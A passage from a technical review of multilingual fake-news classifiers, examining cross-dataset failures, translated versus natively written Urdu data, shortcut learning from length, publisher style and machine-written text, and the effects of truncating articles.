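| English | 99.1 | CoAID | 42.2 |
| Spanish | 99.2 | Spanish fake news | 47.8 |
| Portuguese | 98.6 | Fake.Br | 47.3 |
| Chinese | 98.6 | CHECKED | 47.7 |
| Hindi | 99.0 | Constraint | 59.0 |

LaBSE lost between 40 and 57 points on the outside datasets without any change of language. Within BLUFF, it lost less than two points between high-resource and low-resource languages. The outside datasets differ from BLUFF in subject (CoAID covers only Covid-19) and in how their makers assigned labels, so the losses have several causes. Still, most of what LaBSE learned from BLUFF did little to help it separate true from false news elsewhere.

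BLUFF's language gap measures how well an encoder carries whatever it learned from BLUFF into another language. If it mainly learned the negative tone of the fakes or the marks of machine editing, a small gap shows that those cues survive translation, not that a classifier would judge Swahili news almost as well as English news. On real news, the gap could be smaller than 9.9 points, because a classifier that is near guessing in English can't get much worse in Swahili. It could also be larger, because real Swahili news contains people, places and rumours that BLUFF's texts lack.

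Several encoders did slightly better on low-resource languages in the outside test. XLM-RoBERTa, for example, scored 53.7 on them and 46.2 on high-resource ones. Lucas and colleagues suggest that BLUFF's multilingual training helped with low-resource languages. But both scores are close to 50, and the languages come from different datasets, so the reversal is weak evidence about the effect of language.

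### Can translated text stand in for native text?

BLUFF relies on translation because labelled news is scarce in most languages, as do other datasets. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of data for Indian languages, lists Tamil and Malayalam collections that researchers made by translating existing ones. It also lists a Tamil collection of 2,949 fake and 2,324 genuine items that another team gathered from the web and labelled by hand, so it is possible to build such a dataset without translation.

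Two Urdu datasets give some idea of the difference. Ali, Pfahringer and Smith (2025), in *Fake News Classification in Urdu*, trained the same models on both. The makers of UFN2021 produced it by machine-translating English articles under human supervision. For UrduFake2021, journalists took real Urdu articles and wrote false versions in the style of ordinary news. Accuracy on held-out articles was as follows:

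| Model | UFN2021 (translated) | UrduFake2021 (written in Urdu) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-weighting model | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| mBERT | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.89 | 0.84 |

On the translated articles, a simple model that only weighs words did slightly better than both encoders. On the articles written in Urdu, that model scored 11 points below XLM-RoBERTa, and mBERT did little better than the 0.58 it would have scored by calling every article real. Testing mBERT only on the translated articles would have suggested far better results than it achieved on those written in Urdu.

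UFN2021 may have been easy for reasons other than translation. The English originals may already have used different words for true and false stories, and the journalists who wrote the fakes in UrduFake2021 tried to make them sound like real news. A stricter test would compare true and false articles written by people in Urdu with translated articles that cover the same events and have the same labels. BLUFF can't be used for that comparison in low-resource languages because it has no human-written real samples in them.

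Translated texts may also be easier to classify, or simply different. A translated CNN report does not contain the local politicians, proverbs and old scandals on which a rumour in Hausa might depend. Translation systems tend to choose common words and regular sentences, which removes slang and spelling variants. Quality filters can skew the sample further. In BLUFF, 9.9 percent of the fakes failed the translation checks, compared with only 2.2 percent of the real texts, so fakes that are hard to translate are under-represented. *AZFAKENEWS* makes the related point that inventing realistic articles requires deep native-speaker knowledge.

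Translated text is still well suited to testing whether a change of language alone makes a classifier less reliable. A classifier that fails on translations will probably also do poorly on texts originally written in the language, but success on translations is much weaker evidence that it will do well on those texts. Estimating how often it will be wrong in Hausa requires articles that people wrote in Hausa.

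### More Urdu before the labels

If an encoder has been trained on too little text in a language, developers can train it on more before training it on labels, a method called domain-adaptive or continued pretraining. Ali and colleagues tried this with Urdu, which has about 232 million speakers but made up only a small part of the original training text of XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT.

The researchers joined 1,038,340 Urdu news articles together and cut the text into pieces of 128 tokens. They continued each encoder's original training on these pieces, hiding 15 percent of the tokens for the encoder to predict. They then added a classifying layer and trained it alone for 20 passes through the labelled data, so that its early errors would not damage the encoder. Finally, they slowly adjusted the whole model over 20 more passes.

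The extra reading made both encoders much better at predicting Urdu news. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell from 11.11 to 3.33 for XLM-RoBERTa and from 12.39 to 2.10 for mBERT. The effect on fake-news detection was far smaller. The table shows accuracy on the held-out fifth of four datasets, including Ax-to-Grind, which Haroon also used:

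| Dataset | Test texts (approx.) | mBERT before | mBERT after | XLM-RoBERTa before | XLM-RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 2,017 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| UFN2023 | 819 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| UFN2021 | 400 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| UrduFake2021 | 260 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

XLM-RoBERTa gained one or two points on every dataset. One point on UrduFake2021 is two or three articles, and two points on UFN2021 are about eight. Ali and colleagues report one result per model, and retraining the same encoder from a different random start could change a score by that much. The gain on Ax-to-Grind, about 40 articles, is less likely to be due to chance, but it only brought XLM-RoBERTa level with an mBERT that had no extra training on Urdu.

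mBERT gained nothing in accuracy and lost two points on two datasets, even though its perplexity had fallen further. (Its F1 on UrduFake2021 did rise, from 0.58 to 0.69.) Ali and colleagues conclude that being better at predicting words does not reliably make an encoder better at classifying news, and that the choice of encoder decides whether the method pays off.

The reading material may have limited the benefit. Sport made up 44 percent of the articles, and the rest were about entertainment, business and technology. There was no category for politics or health, where much misinformation appears. About 70 percent of the articles came from two outlets, Geo News and Dawn News. The real articles in three of the four labelled datasets also came from established Pakistani outlets, so some of the gain could come from recognising how such outlets write.

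Labelled examples may improve an encoder more than unlabelled text does. In BLUFF, XLM-RoBERTa's Urdu score rose from 84.7 to 92.4 when the training data included labelled Urdu texts, though almost all of those were machine-made. Ali and colleagues tested every classifier on the dataset it had trained on, so their gains, too, may not carry over to articles from elsewhere. Their method also needs a large body of news in the language, which Urdu has but many of BLUFF's 58 low-resource languages do not.

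## High scores from article length, publisher and machine-written text

A classifier tested on the same dataset it was trained on can score well by using features that don't bear on truth. Both of Ali and colleagues' encoders reached an accuracy of 0.93 on Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu dataset. Fake articles in that dataset average 117 words and real ones 35, so a model could sort many of them by length alone.

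Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as scoring well on standard benchmarks by exploiting accidental correlations instead of learning the underlying task. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) had already warned of this problem in models trained on publisher labels.

### Why training favours shortcuts

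Verma represents each article as a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on its truth and s is the outlet's signature, meaning its habits of style and formatting. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much knowing the signature reduces uncertainty about the article's label, y. It is zero if the signature and label are independent, and highest if the signature determines the label.

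In a dataset that takes its real articles from one group of publishers and its fake ones from another, the mutual information I(s; y) between the publisher's signature s and the label y is close to its maximum. It is much lower in an ordinary news feed, because the same outlet can publish both true and false articles. Training rewards a model only for matching the labels, so when the signature predicts them as well as the content does, the model tends to learn whichever rule is easier. The same applies to length if s is the number of words.

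A more powerful model doesn't solve this. Verma compared a simple word-weighting model with DistilBERT on ISOT articles about unfamiliar topics, keeping the mix of labels constant. The simple model had an F1 of 0.94 and DistilBERT 0.69, although DistilBERT had done slightly better on familiar topics. Training data in which the signature doesn't predict the label would help, such as true and false articles from the same publisher.

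### Long fakes and short real articles in Urdu

Ax-to-Grind has 5,030 real and 5,053 fake articles on 15 subjects. Its compilers collected articles from the websites of Urdu newspapers and news channels, and took fakes from fact-checking portals and social media captions. Expert journalists checked every article and agreed on nearly all of them, but careful labelling does not prevent a classifier from using article length as a shortcut. Haroon attributes the difference in length between real and fake articles to how they were collected, because genuine breaking news tends to be brief and invented stories tend to be longer opinion pieces.

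Haroon paired this dataset with Notri-Fact, which has 6,677 real and 6,711 fake Urdu articles. Its real articles average about 160 words and its fake ones about 170, so length says little about the label. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on held-out articles from the same dataset and on the whole of the other one:

| Trained on | Tested on | Reported macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
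| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The model trained on Notri-Fact labelled about 77 percent of Ax-to-Grind articles correctly. But the model trained on Ax-to-Grind called 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, although half of them were real.

Haroon attributes the failure to article length. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind learned to label long texts as fake, and nearly every Notri-Fact article is long by Ax-to-Grind's standard. The model trained on Notri-Fact could not rely on length, so it had to learn from the wording, and some of what it learned also applied to Ax-to-Grind.

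### Recomputing the score of 0.005

The reported macro-F1 of 0.005 cannot be right, because a model that caught almost all the fakes cannot score close to zero.

The published counts are enough to work out the correct figure. Let x be the number of real articles among the 38 that the model called real. The other 38 − x were fakes that it missed, so it caught 6,711 − (38 − x) = 6,673 + x of the 6,711 fakes. It therefore labelled 6,673 + 2x of the 13,388 articles correctly, and an accuracy of 0.501 gives an x of about 17.

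| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 6,690 / 13,350 = 0.501 | 6,690 / 6,711 = 0.997 | 0.667 |
| Real | 17 / 38 = 0.447 | 17 / 6,677 = 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Average of the two | | | 0.336 (macro-F1) |

The figure of 0.005 is therefore the F1 for real articles alone, and the macro-F1 is about 0.34. The value of 17 is approximate because the accuracy is rounded. Haroon's reported precision of 0.250 does not fit a value of 17, and would fit better if none of the 38 articles had been real. This hardly affects the macro-F1, which would range from 0.333 if none of the 38 were real to 0.340 if all of them were.

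The collapse is still real, since a classifier that flags 99.7 percent of true articles is useless. But the corrected score of 0.34 is what a model gets by giving every article the same label. Haroon argues that only a model following a single rule unrelated to meaning could score as low as 0.005, and the corrected score does not support that argument. The label counts show that the model nearly always gave the same answer, but not which feature of the texts caused this.

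### Testing the length explanation

To test the effect of length, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to its first 50 words, then retrained and retested the model. Its score fell from 0.929 to 0.922, a difference of about 14 of the 2,017 test articles. Haroon concludes that length raised the original score only slightly and that the first 50 words contain enough other information to predict the label.

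That is a reasonable conclusion about Ax-to-Grind, but it does not explain the collapse on Notri-Fact. Cutting articles to 50 words also leaves some of the length signal in place. Many real articles were already shorter than that, while every longer fake now has exactly 50 words, so a model could still learn that texts of exactly 50 words are usually fake.

The averages may also exaggerate how well length separates the classes. Half of all articles in Ax-to-Grind have 39 tokens or fewer, while one in twenty has 545 or more, so a small number of very long texts raises the average. None of Haroon's 13 experiments uses a classifier that receives only the word count, which would show how well length alone predicts an article's class.

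They also do not include a test of the 50-word model on Notri-Fact. An even simpler test, with no new training, would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words, the average length of a real Ax-to-Grind article, and run the original model on them. If the model then classified many of them as real, length would be a likely cause of the collapse. If it still classified nearly all of them as fake, the cause would probably be something else.

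Differences in text format and subject may also be causes. A 35-word news item may be little more than a headline and a summary, whereas each Notri-Fact text joins a headline to the body of an article. The model may have learned to treat body text as a sign of a fake. Frequent words in Ax-to-Grind include "Pakistan", "Trump" and "president", while those in Notri-Fact include "team", "runs", "match" and "film". A model that used only word weights scored 0.86 on Ax-to-Grind, so vocabulary alone separates its two classes fairly well.

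The threshold may also have contributed. Suppose the model gave most real Notri-Fact articles a fake score of 0.90 and most fakes 0.99. The usual threshold of 0.5 would flag both groups as fake, but a threshold of 0.95 would separate them well. Haroon reports only the labels, not the scores, so we can't tell whether this happened. Length is still a plausible explanation because it accounts for the model's choice of "fake" over "real" and for the better result in the other direction, though nobody has tested it directly.

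### Publisher style in ISOT and WELFake

Haroon repeated the experiment with two English datasets, WELFake and ISOT. After duplicates were removed, WELFake had 63,121 articles, with fake ones averaging 893 words and real ones 679. Haroon drew 10,000 articles of each class from ISOT, where fake ones averaged 429 words and real ones 395. The model scored 0.986 on held-out articles from WELFake and 1.000 on those from ISOT. The reported macro-F1 was 0.006 when the model was trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, and 0.251 when the datasets were swapped.

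Haroon suggests that length contributed here too, but the model's input contained little information about length. The input is limited to 256 tokens, and most articles in both datasets are longer than that, whatever their label. A 700-word article and a 900-word article are therefore both cut to the same length. Haroon's other explanation, publisher style, is more likely.

ISOT's real articles all come from Reuters, and Verma found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2 percent of them and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. The dataset also contained duplicates, so 19 percent of the test articles had copies in the training set. When Verma deleted the agency's name and removed the duplicates, the F1 of a simple word-weighting model fell only from 0.994 to 0.981.

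The remaining differences are spread throughout the text. The model still scored 0.926 after Verma removed the 1,000 words it relied on most. With no words removed and only 543 training articles, it scored 0.933. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which news agencies use routinely. Signs of a fake included "video", "featured image" and "getty", which come from how websites present pictures. Removing a few of these words therefore does not make ISOT a test of truthfulness.

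A model that has learned these habits has few useful cues when the publishers change. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained the encoder BERT on ISOT. The model's macro-F1 was 0.999 on held-out ISOT articles, 0.354 on a dataset from the website Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. Both low scores are close to what a model would get by giving every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where about three quarters of the articles are real, its accuracy was 0.285, so it must have labeled most of the real ones fake.

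#### The puzzling result from WELFake to ISOT

WELFake may contain much of ISOT, so publisher style does not easily explain why a model trained on WELFake would fail on ISOT. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, the dataset's own page, lists "Reuters" as one of its four sources, and *Dac-Fake* (2025) describes a "Reuter" dataset with the same numbers of real and fake articles as ISOT. Haroon found no identical texts in WELFake and ISOT, but an exact comparison would miss copies with small differences in formatting.

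If WELFake contains much of ISOT, a model trained on it should classify Reuters articles as real and do well on ISOT. A model can also do well without such an overlap. Kishi and colleagues' model trained on the Kaggle dataset scored 0.816 on ISOT, although one trained on FakeNewsNet scored only 0.482.

Haroon's figures for this test also conflict. An accuracy of 0.500 suggests that the model gave nearly every article the same label, as in the Urdu test. In that case, 0.006 is again the F1 for one class, and the macro-F1 is about 0.33. But if 0.006 is the macro-F1, the model got almost everything wrong, as a good classifier would if it had learned from labels in which "real" and "fake" were swapped.

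The numbers of duplicates removed somewhat support the idea that the labels were swapped. WELFake's page lists 35,028 real and 37,106 fake articles, and Haroon's cleaned version has 28,330 real and 34,791 fake. If the labels are correct, cleaning removed 6,698 real articles and 2,315 fake ones. If they were swapped, it removed 237 real articles and 8,776 fake ones. The second pattern is much closer to that of ISOT, where Verma found 225 duplicates among the real articles and 6,026 among the fake ones.

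This is circumstantial evidence, and it would require the reported accuracy to be wrong. The accuracy and precision reported for training on ISOT and testing on WELFake match those of a model that gives every article the same label on an evenly split test set, but the WELFake articles are not evenly split. Until someone repeats the two tests, the results from Verma and from Kishi and colleagues are better evidence that models trained on ISOT learn publisher style.

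#### Adding more publishers

Kishi and colleagues also tried to weaken the shortcut by adding articles from many more outlets. They added about 408,000 articles from NELA-GT-2019, a collection with publisher labels, to each smaller training set. The score of the model trained on ISOT then rose from 0.354 to 0.704 on the Kaggle dataset and from 0.224 to 0.589 on FakeNewsNet, while falling by less than a point on ISOT itself. Across all three training sets, scores on other datasets rose by 27 points on average.

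Including more publishers seems to make any one outlet's style less useful as a clue, but the problem remains because the added labels still describe publishers rather than individual articles. A model trained only on the 2019 collection scored 0.787 on held-out articles from that collection but 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which follows the same labelling policy.

### True claims written by a language model

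Short claims avoid some of these problems because they carry no agency tag or picture credit and vary less in length. *PolyTruth* (Gouliev, Wang and Waters, 2025) introduces a dataset of 60,486 short statements in more than 25 languages, half true and half false. Most have 10 to 15 words. The false ones are claims that European fact-checkers debunked between 2009 and 2024.

Gouliev and colleagues trained five multilingual models on about 48,000 of the statements. They kept statements from the same fact-checking report together, so that a claim in the test set would not have its correction in the training set. The table gives accuracy on all languages in percent, and the F1 for false statements in two groups of languages:

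| Model | Accuracy | F1, high-resource | F1, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemBERT | 87.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 85.4 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| mT5 | 84.6 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| XLM | 81.0 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| mBERT | 79.3 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

In this study, a language is "high-resource" if the dataset contains more than about 1,000 statements in it, regardless of how much text exists in that language. The high-resource average includes languages such as Spanish and English, and the low-resource average includes languages such as Greek and Slovak. The paper inconsistently lists Hungarian in both groups. All the models had some labelled examples in every language, so the gap between the groups at least partly reflects how many examples each language had.

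The low-resource scores are also weaker than they look. Half the statements are false, so a model that labeled every statement false would have an F1 of 0.67. XLM only matches that score, and mBERT does worse.

The source of the true statements is a more serious problem. Gouliev and colleagues had a language model from OpenAI write a true counterpart to each false claim. When no direct correction was available, they took a true statement from the news. Because people wrote the false statements and a machine wrote most of the true ones, a classifier could learn to tell machine-written text from human-written text instead of true from false.

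A model could also learn the form of a correction. One false claim in the dataset is that Spain will ban gas ovens in homes from 2025. Its true counterpart is that the government is only considering subsidies for efficient appliances and that no such ban exists. Five of the six true statements printed in the paper contain a denial, and the sixth is that a water company and a health authority confirm that Tallinn's tap water is safe. A model could score well by treating denials and official statements as true and alarming announcements as false. That rule would fail on a false denial, such as a government denying a plan that it has.

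These clues appear in every language in the dataset, so a multilingual model could learn them from Russian statements and apply them to Greek ones. The lower scores for low-resource languages could then partly measure how well each model detects machine-written text or denials in those languages. The accuracy of 87 percent does not rule this out, because a single sentence often contains too little text to show who wrote it.

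The errors that Gouliev and colleagues give as examples also suggest that the models rely heavily on form. The models did poorly on claims that required factual knowledge, such as a claim that a country has only 5,000 people. They also did worse than expected in Romanian, where many of the false claims were subtle statements about medicine.

Wan and colleagues came closer to testing only knowledge of facts. They turned questions and answers from two English collections into statements, using correct answers for the true ones and plausible wrong answers for the false ones. One true statement is that people were last on the Moon in December 1972. The same rules produced both classes, so tone and form revealed little about whether a statement was true. Trained classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. Each collection had only 1,000 statements, so the classifiers had far fewer training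 examples than in PolyTruth, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

Researchers could measure how much the machine-written style contributes to PolyTruth's scores by having the same language model rewrite the false statements too, or by testing the trained classifiers on true and false claims that people wrote. Gouliev and colleagues did neither. BLUFF's encoders lost much of their accuracy on outside datasets, so PolyTruth's might as well.

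### Sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Wan and colleagues also tested directly whether classifiers learn shortcuts when the training data offers them. They used 14 existing datasets and the two they had made from questions and answers, and looked at four features:

- Sentiment, meaning whether the text is positive or negative.
- Style, meaning whether it is subjective or neutral.
- Topic, divided into two groups, one with subjects such as sport and health and the other with subjects such as politics and crime.
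- Perplexity (how hard the words are to predict), which tends to be lower for machine-written text.

For each feature, they selected training articles in which the feature matched the label perfectly. For example, every negative text might be real and every positive one fake. They then reversed the match in the test set, which would cause errors only if the classifier had learned the feature instead of how to judge truth. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on an equal number of randomly chosen texts.

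The table gives the accuracy in percent of a classifier built on the encoder DeBERTa, for a collection of Twitter rumours called Pheme and for GossipCop, with the number of test texts in brackets:

| Feature | Pheme, random training | Pheme, misleading training | GossipCop, random training | GossipCop, misleading training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7 | 31.0 (29) | 47.6 | 57.1 (21) |
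| Style | 85.4 | 70.7 (41) | 82.5 | 70.0 (40) |
| Topic | 79.7 | 64.1 (64) | 88.2 | 85.3 (34) |
| Perplexity | 82.5 | 42.1 (57) | 79.1 | 25.6 (43) |

An accuracy well below 50 percent means the classifier followed the misleading feature. Perplexity misled it badly on both datasets, which makes it more plausible that the classifiers trained on PolyTruth picked up signs of machine writing.

The individual figures are rough because the test sets contain between 2 and 92 texts and Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs. On one dataset with only two test texts, misleading training appears to raise accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. The experiment also shows what a classifier does when a feature predicts the label perfectly, which is rare in practice. Wan and colleagues found that real and fake texts were similar on these four features in most datasets. The risk is greater in a dataset such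 as BLUFF, whose fakes are mostly negative in tone.

In a larger experiment, Wan and colleagues created the shortcuts themselves by having the language model Llama-3-8B rewrite the texts, for example in a positive or negative tone or with simple or complex words. Again, the added feature matched the label in training, and they reversed the match in the test. Each test set had up to 200 texts. DeBERTa's average accuracy across the 16 datasets fell from 80.2 percent to 19.2 percent when the added feature was sentiment, and to 6.4 percent when it was word choice.

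Even general instructions to the language model created a shortcut. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 11.2 percent when the language model was given one instruction for real texts and another for fakes, such as "paraphrase" and "write a piece of news". DeBERTa had learned to recognise which instruction had produced a text. Some of these instructions leave obvious traces. For example, the one asking for a news story led the language model to invent many details.

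The classifiers also became more confident as their answers got worse. They were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. A platform may send only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer, and a classifier that is confident when wrong would send too few.

### Rewriting texts to remove the clues

Wan and colleagues propose using a language model to remove the shortcuts as well. It rewrites every text before training and again before each verdict, much as AdSent does with tone. They tried three kinds of rewriting: a paraphrase, a summary of the facts, and a version with a neutral tone or style. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy in percent on the 16 datasets:

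| Feature added to the texts | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone (formal or informal) | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

Rewriting greatly improved accuracy when the added feature was strong, but did not restore the original 80.2 percent. In most cases the classifier stayed close to or below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The largest improvement Wan and colleagues report, 838 percent, is another classifier's rise from 6.8 to 63.9 percent. Combining two kinds of rewriting worked better in some tests. On tweets about vaccines with added sentiment, making the text neutral and then summarising it raised DeBERTa's accuracy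 to 69.2 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for making it neutral alone.

The language model was bad at imitating writers of a particular age or gender, so those features hardly misled the classifier and left little for rewriting to remove. For both features, every kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by one to five points, perhaps because it sometimes changed the facts.

Wan and colleagues tested the remedy only on the shortcuts they had added, not on the four features that occur naturally in the datasets. It would probably leave some clues in place. For example, a summary of a political article is still about politics. If a language model paraphrased all of PolyTruth's statements, the true and false ones would both be machine-written, but a sentence reporting that no ban exists would still be a denial.

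## Headlines, keywords and cut-off articles

A misinformation classifier often receives only part of an article. A social media preview shows a headline and an image, and a paywall cuts off the text after a few sentences. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people share more than three quarters of links without opening them, so many readers also see only the preview.

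Researchers can test a classifier on fragments by shortening the training and test articles equally (matched truncation) or by training on full articles and shortening only the test articles (mismatched truncation). Mismatched truncation is closer to everyday use, where a classifier is applied to fragments it wasn't trained to handle.

Write A(full, short) for the accuracy of a model trained on full articles and tested on short ones. The total loss from cutting then splits into two parts:

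A(full, full) − A(full, short) = [A(full, full) − A(short, short)] + [A(short, short) − A(full, short)]

The left bracket is the information loss. Fragments contain fewer clues, so even a model retrained on them usually does worse. The right bracket is the unfamiliarity loss, which occurs because the original model never saw fragments in training. A matched experiment measures only the information loss.

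### SLIM: retraining on a quarter of the words

Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, built a framework called SLIM to find out how little of an article a classifier needs. They trained the encoder XLNet separately on full articles, keywords, named entities (such as people and places), titles and authors' names. One of their datasets, ReCOVery, contains 2,029 articles about the coronavirus from early 2020. The other, Fake_And_Real_News, dates from around the 2016 American election. The table gives accuracy in percent:

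| Input | ReCOVery | Fake_And_Real_News |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.6 | 97.6 |
| Keywords (a quarter of the words) and title | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Keywords alone | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Named entities | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Title | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| Author's name | 77.0 | not tested |
| Always choosing the larger class | 65.2 | 52.0 |

Cao and colleagues retrained the model for each kind of input, so these figures don't show how a classifier trained on full articles would perform with three quarters of an article missing. The model that scored 82.3 percent on titles was trained on titles, and the model trained on full articles was never tested on them. The 13.3-point gap between full text and titles on ReCOVery therefore reflects the information missing from titles. How much further the score would fall for a model not trained on titles is unknown.

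The keywords also depend on the whole article. The program turns the full text into one list of numbers and each word into another. It then picks words one at a time, always taking the word with the highest value of

0.5 × (similarity to the article) − 0.5 × (greatest similarity to a word already picked)

SLIM chooses keywords that represent the article without repeating each other. It needs the full text to do this, so someone who has only the opening paragraph can't choose keywords this way. SLIM could reduce the computation needed to classify complete articles, but it can't repair a fragment or a page damaged by scanning.

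The ReCOVery test set is also small, with 120 true and 64 fake articles. At 82.3 percent accuracy on 184 articles, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.823 × 0.177 / 184), or about 5.5 points either way. The gap between full text and keywords is only five articles. Cao and colleagues report margins of less than one point, but those show how much the score varied over five training runs, not how much it depends on which articles are in the test set.

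On Fake_And_Real_News, which has 1,148 test articles, using keywords lowers the score by 4.8 points, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that keeping 30 percent of the words preserves about 99 percent of full-text accuracy on multiple datasets. Their charts show this for ReCOVery, but only a little over 96 percent for Fake_And_Real_News.

### What an author's name can reveal

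The model that read only the author's name was right 77.0 percent of the time, even though the name contains no information about whether a particular article is true. Calling every article true would have been right about 12 percentage points less often.

The likely explanation is how ReCOVery chose its articles. It examined about 2,000 publishers and kept 60 whose credibility was extremely high or extremely low, so the labels largely separate two groups of publishers. A journalist's name can reveal the publisher if the same journalist also wrote articles in the training set. Titles could also reveal it, since outlets have their own headline styles. Fake_And_Real_News has a similar weakness, because its real articles came from outlets such as the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Guardian, and its fake ones from a separate collection on Kaggle.

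The keyword result also suggests that the model relied on something other than the articles' claims. A list of keywords that includes "vaccine", "causes" and "infertility" could come from an article claiming that vaccines cause infertility or from one refuting it. A model that reaches 92.9 percent on such lists has probably learned which words each group of publishers tends to use.

A fairer test would keep all articles from some publishers out of training. When Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues did this in their study of news sites, accuracy fell sharply. Nobody has published the same test for SLIM's titles and keywords.

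### Other matched experiments

In several other matched experiments, headlines were nearly as useful as full articles. Verma trained a word-weighting model on ISOT and got an F1 of 0.927 from titles alone, 0.977 from bodies alone and 0.981 from both. The model may have scored well on titles mainly because Reuters headlines are easy to recognise.

Esmaeilzadeh, Peh and Xu (2019), in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization and Fake News Detection*, used 6,335 political articles from the compiler of Fake_And_Real_News. An older type of neural network reached 92 percent accuracy on article bodies, 91 percent on headlines and 93 percent on summaries written by another program. They conclude that summarising improves detection, but their test set held about 630 articles, so a one-point difference is only about six articles. Both this study and Haroon's 50-word cap on Urdu articles, which lowered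 the score by less than a point, were matched tests.

*Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment that added text step by step, with the aim of catching false stories before they spread on social media. It used 240 stories rated by PolitiFact and 180 rated by BuzzFeed, half of them fake. The model counted features such as word frequencies, grammatical patterns and emotional words, and did not use an encoder. With full articles, it reached 89.2 percent accuracy on the PolitiFact stories and 87.9 percent on the BuzzFeed ones.

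They then shortened both the training and test articles, first to the headline alone and then to the headline plus one, two or more randomly chosen paragraphs. Their model beat an earlier linguistic model on headlines alone, and the two did about equally well with more paragraphs. The scores for shortened articles appear only in a chart. Each test set held about 48 PolitiFact or 36 BuzzFeed stories, so a single story could move a score by two or three points. Random paragraphs also differ from real fragments, which usually contain the opening.

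They also found that fake headlines in both collections resembled the body of the article less than true headlines did. This similarity was the most informative of the features designed to detect clickbait, and a program can't compute it from a headline alone. Cutting an article therefore removes clues that depend on comparing its parts, as well as those in the missing sentences.

Comparing datasets whose texts differ in length is a weaker way to study the same question. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) reports that models exceeded 96 percent accuracy on two datasets that average 644 and 765 words per article, and did worse on LIAR, which averages 18 words. It attributes the gap to the extra information in longer articles. But LIAR also differs from the other two in its sources and labels, so this comparison can't establish how much of the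 gap comes from length.

### The missing test

Few if any published experiments train a misinformation classifier on full articles and then test it on fragments of similar articles. A platform would most need this test before running a finished classifier on headlines. *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News* (2019) reports that a classifier's accuracy levelled off after 90 words of an article, but that could happen whether the classifier was trained on full articles or on articles cut to the same length as the test articles.

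*AIDetx* (2024) uses the mismatched design for a related task, distinguishing machine-written from human-written text. The researchers trained a program on all their training data and tested it on 3,000 texts of about 1,500 characters, showing it the first 50 characters, then the first 100, and so on. Accuracy rose with length and levelled off after about 400 characters on one dataset and 600 on another, or roughly 70 to 100 English words. Accuracy may level off later for misinformation classifiers, because an article's only false statement may come many paragraphs in, whereas signs of machine writing can appear in any sentence.

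The loss from unfamiliarity could be large if a classifier uses length as a shortcut. In the Urdu dataset Ax-to-Grind, real articles are much shorter than fake ones. If a model trained on it learned to treat short texts as real, it would tend to label fake articles as real when they were cut to a headline. Zhou, Jain and colleagues included the number of sentences among their features, which would make a headline look like an extremely short article.

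A classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 may also miss fake headlines, because they contain fewer clues than full articles and so may score lower. Choosing a lower threshold requires labelled fragments.

A classifier with a 256-token window gives the same verdict on a 1,000-token article and on its first 256 tokens, but only because it never processes the rest of the article.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could take a trained classifier and its held-out articles, cut each article to its title and to its first 50, 100 and 200 words, and record the macro-F1, the false-positive rate and the share of verdicts that change. Retraining the classifier at each length would then show how much of the drop in performance comes from missing information, and the rest would come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with short text. If unfamiliarity accounted for much of the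 drop, researchers could try training on a mixture of full articles and fragments.

### The same window holds less text in some languages

Many encoders, including XLM-RoBERTa, read at most 512 tokens. How much of an article fits depends on how finely the tokeniser splits its words. For a 600-word article:

| Tokens per word | Tokens in the article | Kept by a 512-token window | Kept by a 256-token window |
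|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 780 | 66% | 33% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 43% | 21% |
| 3 | 1,800 | 28% | 14% |

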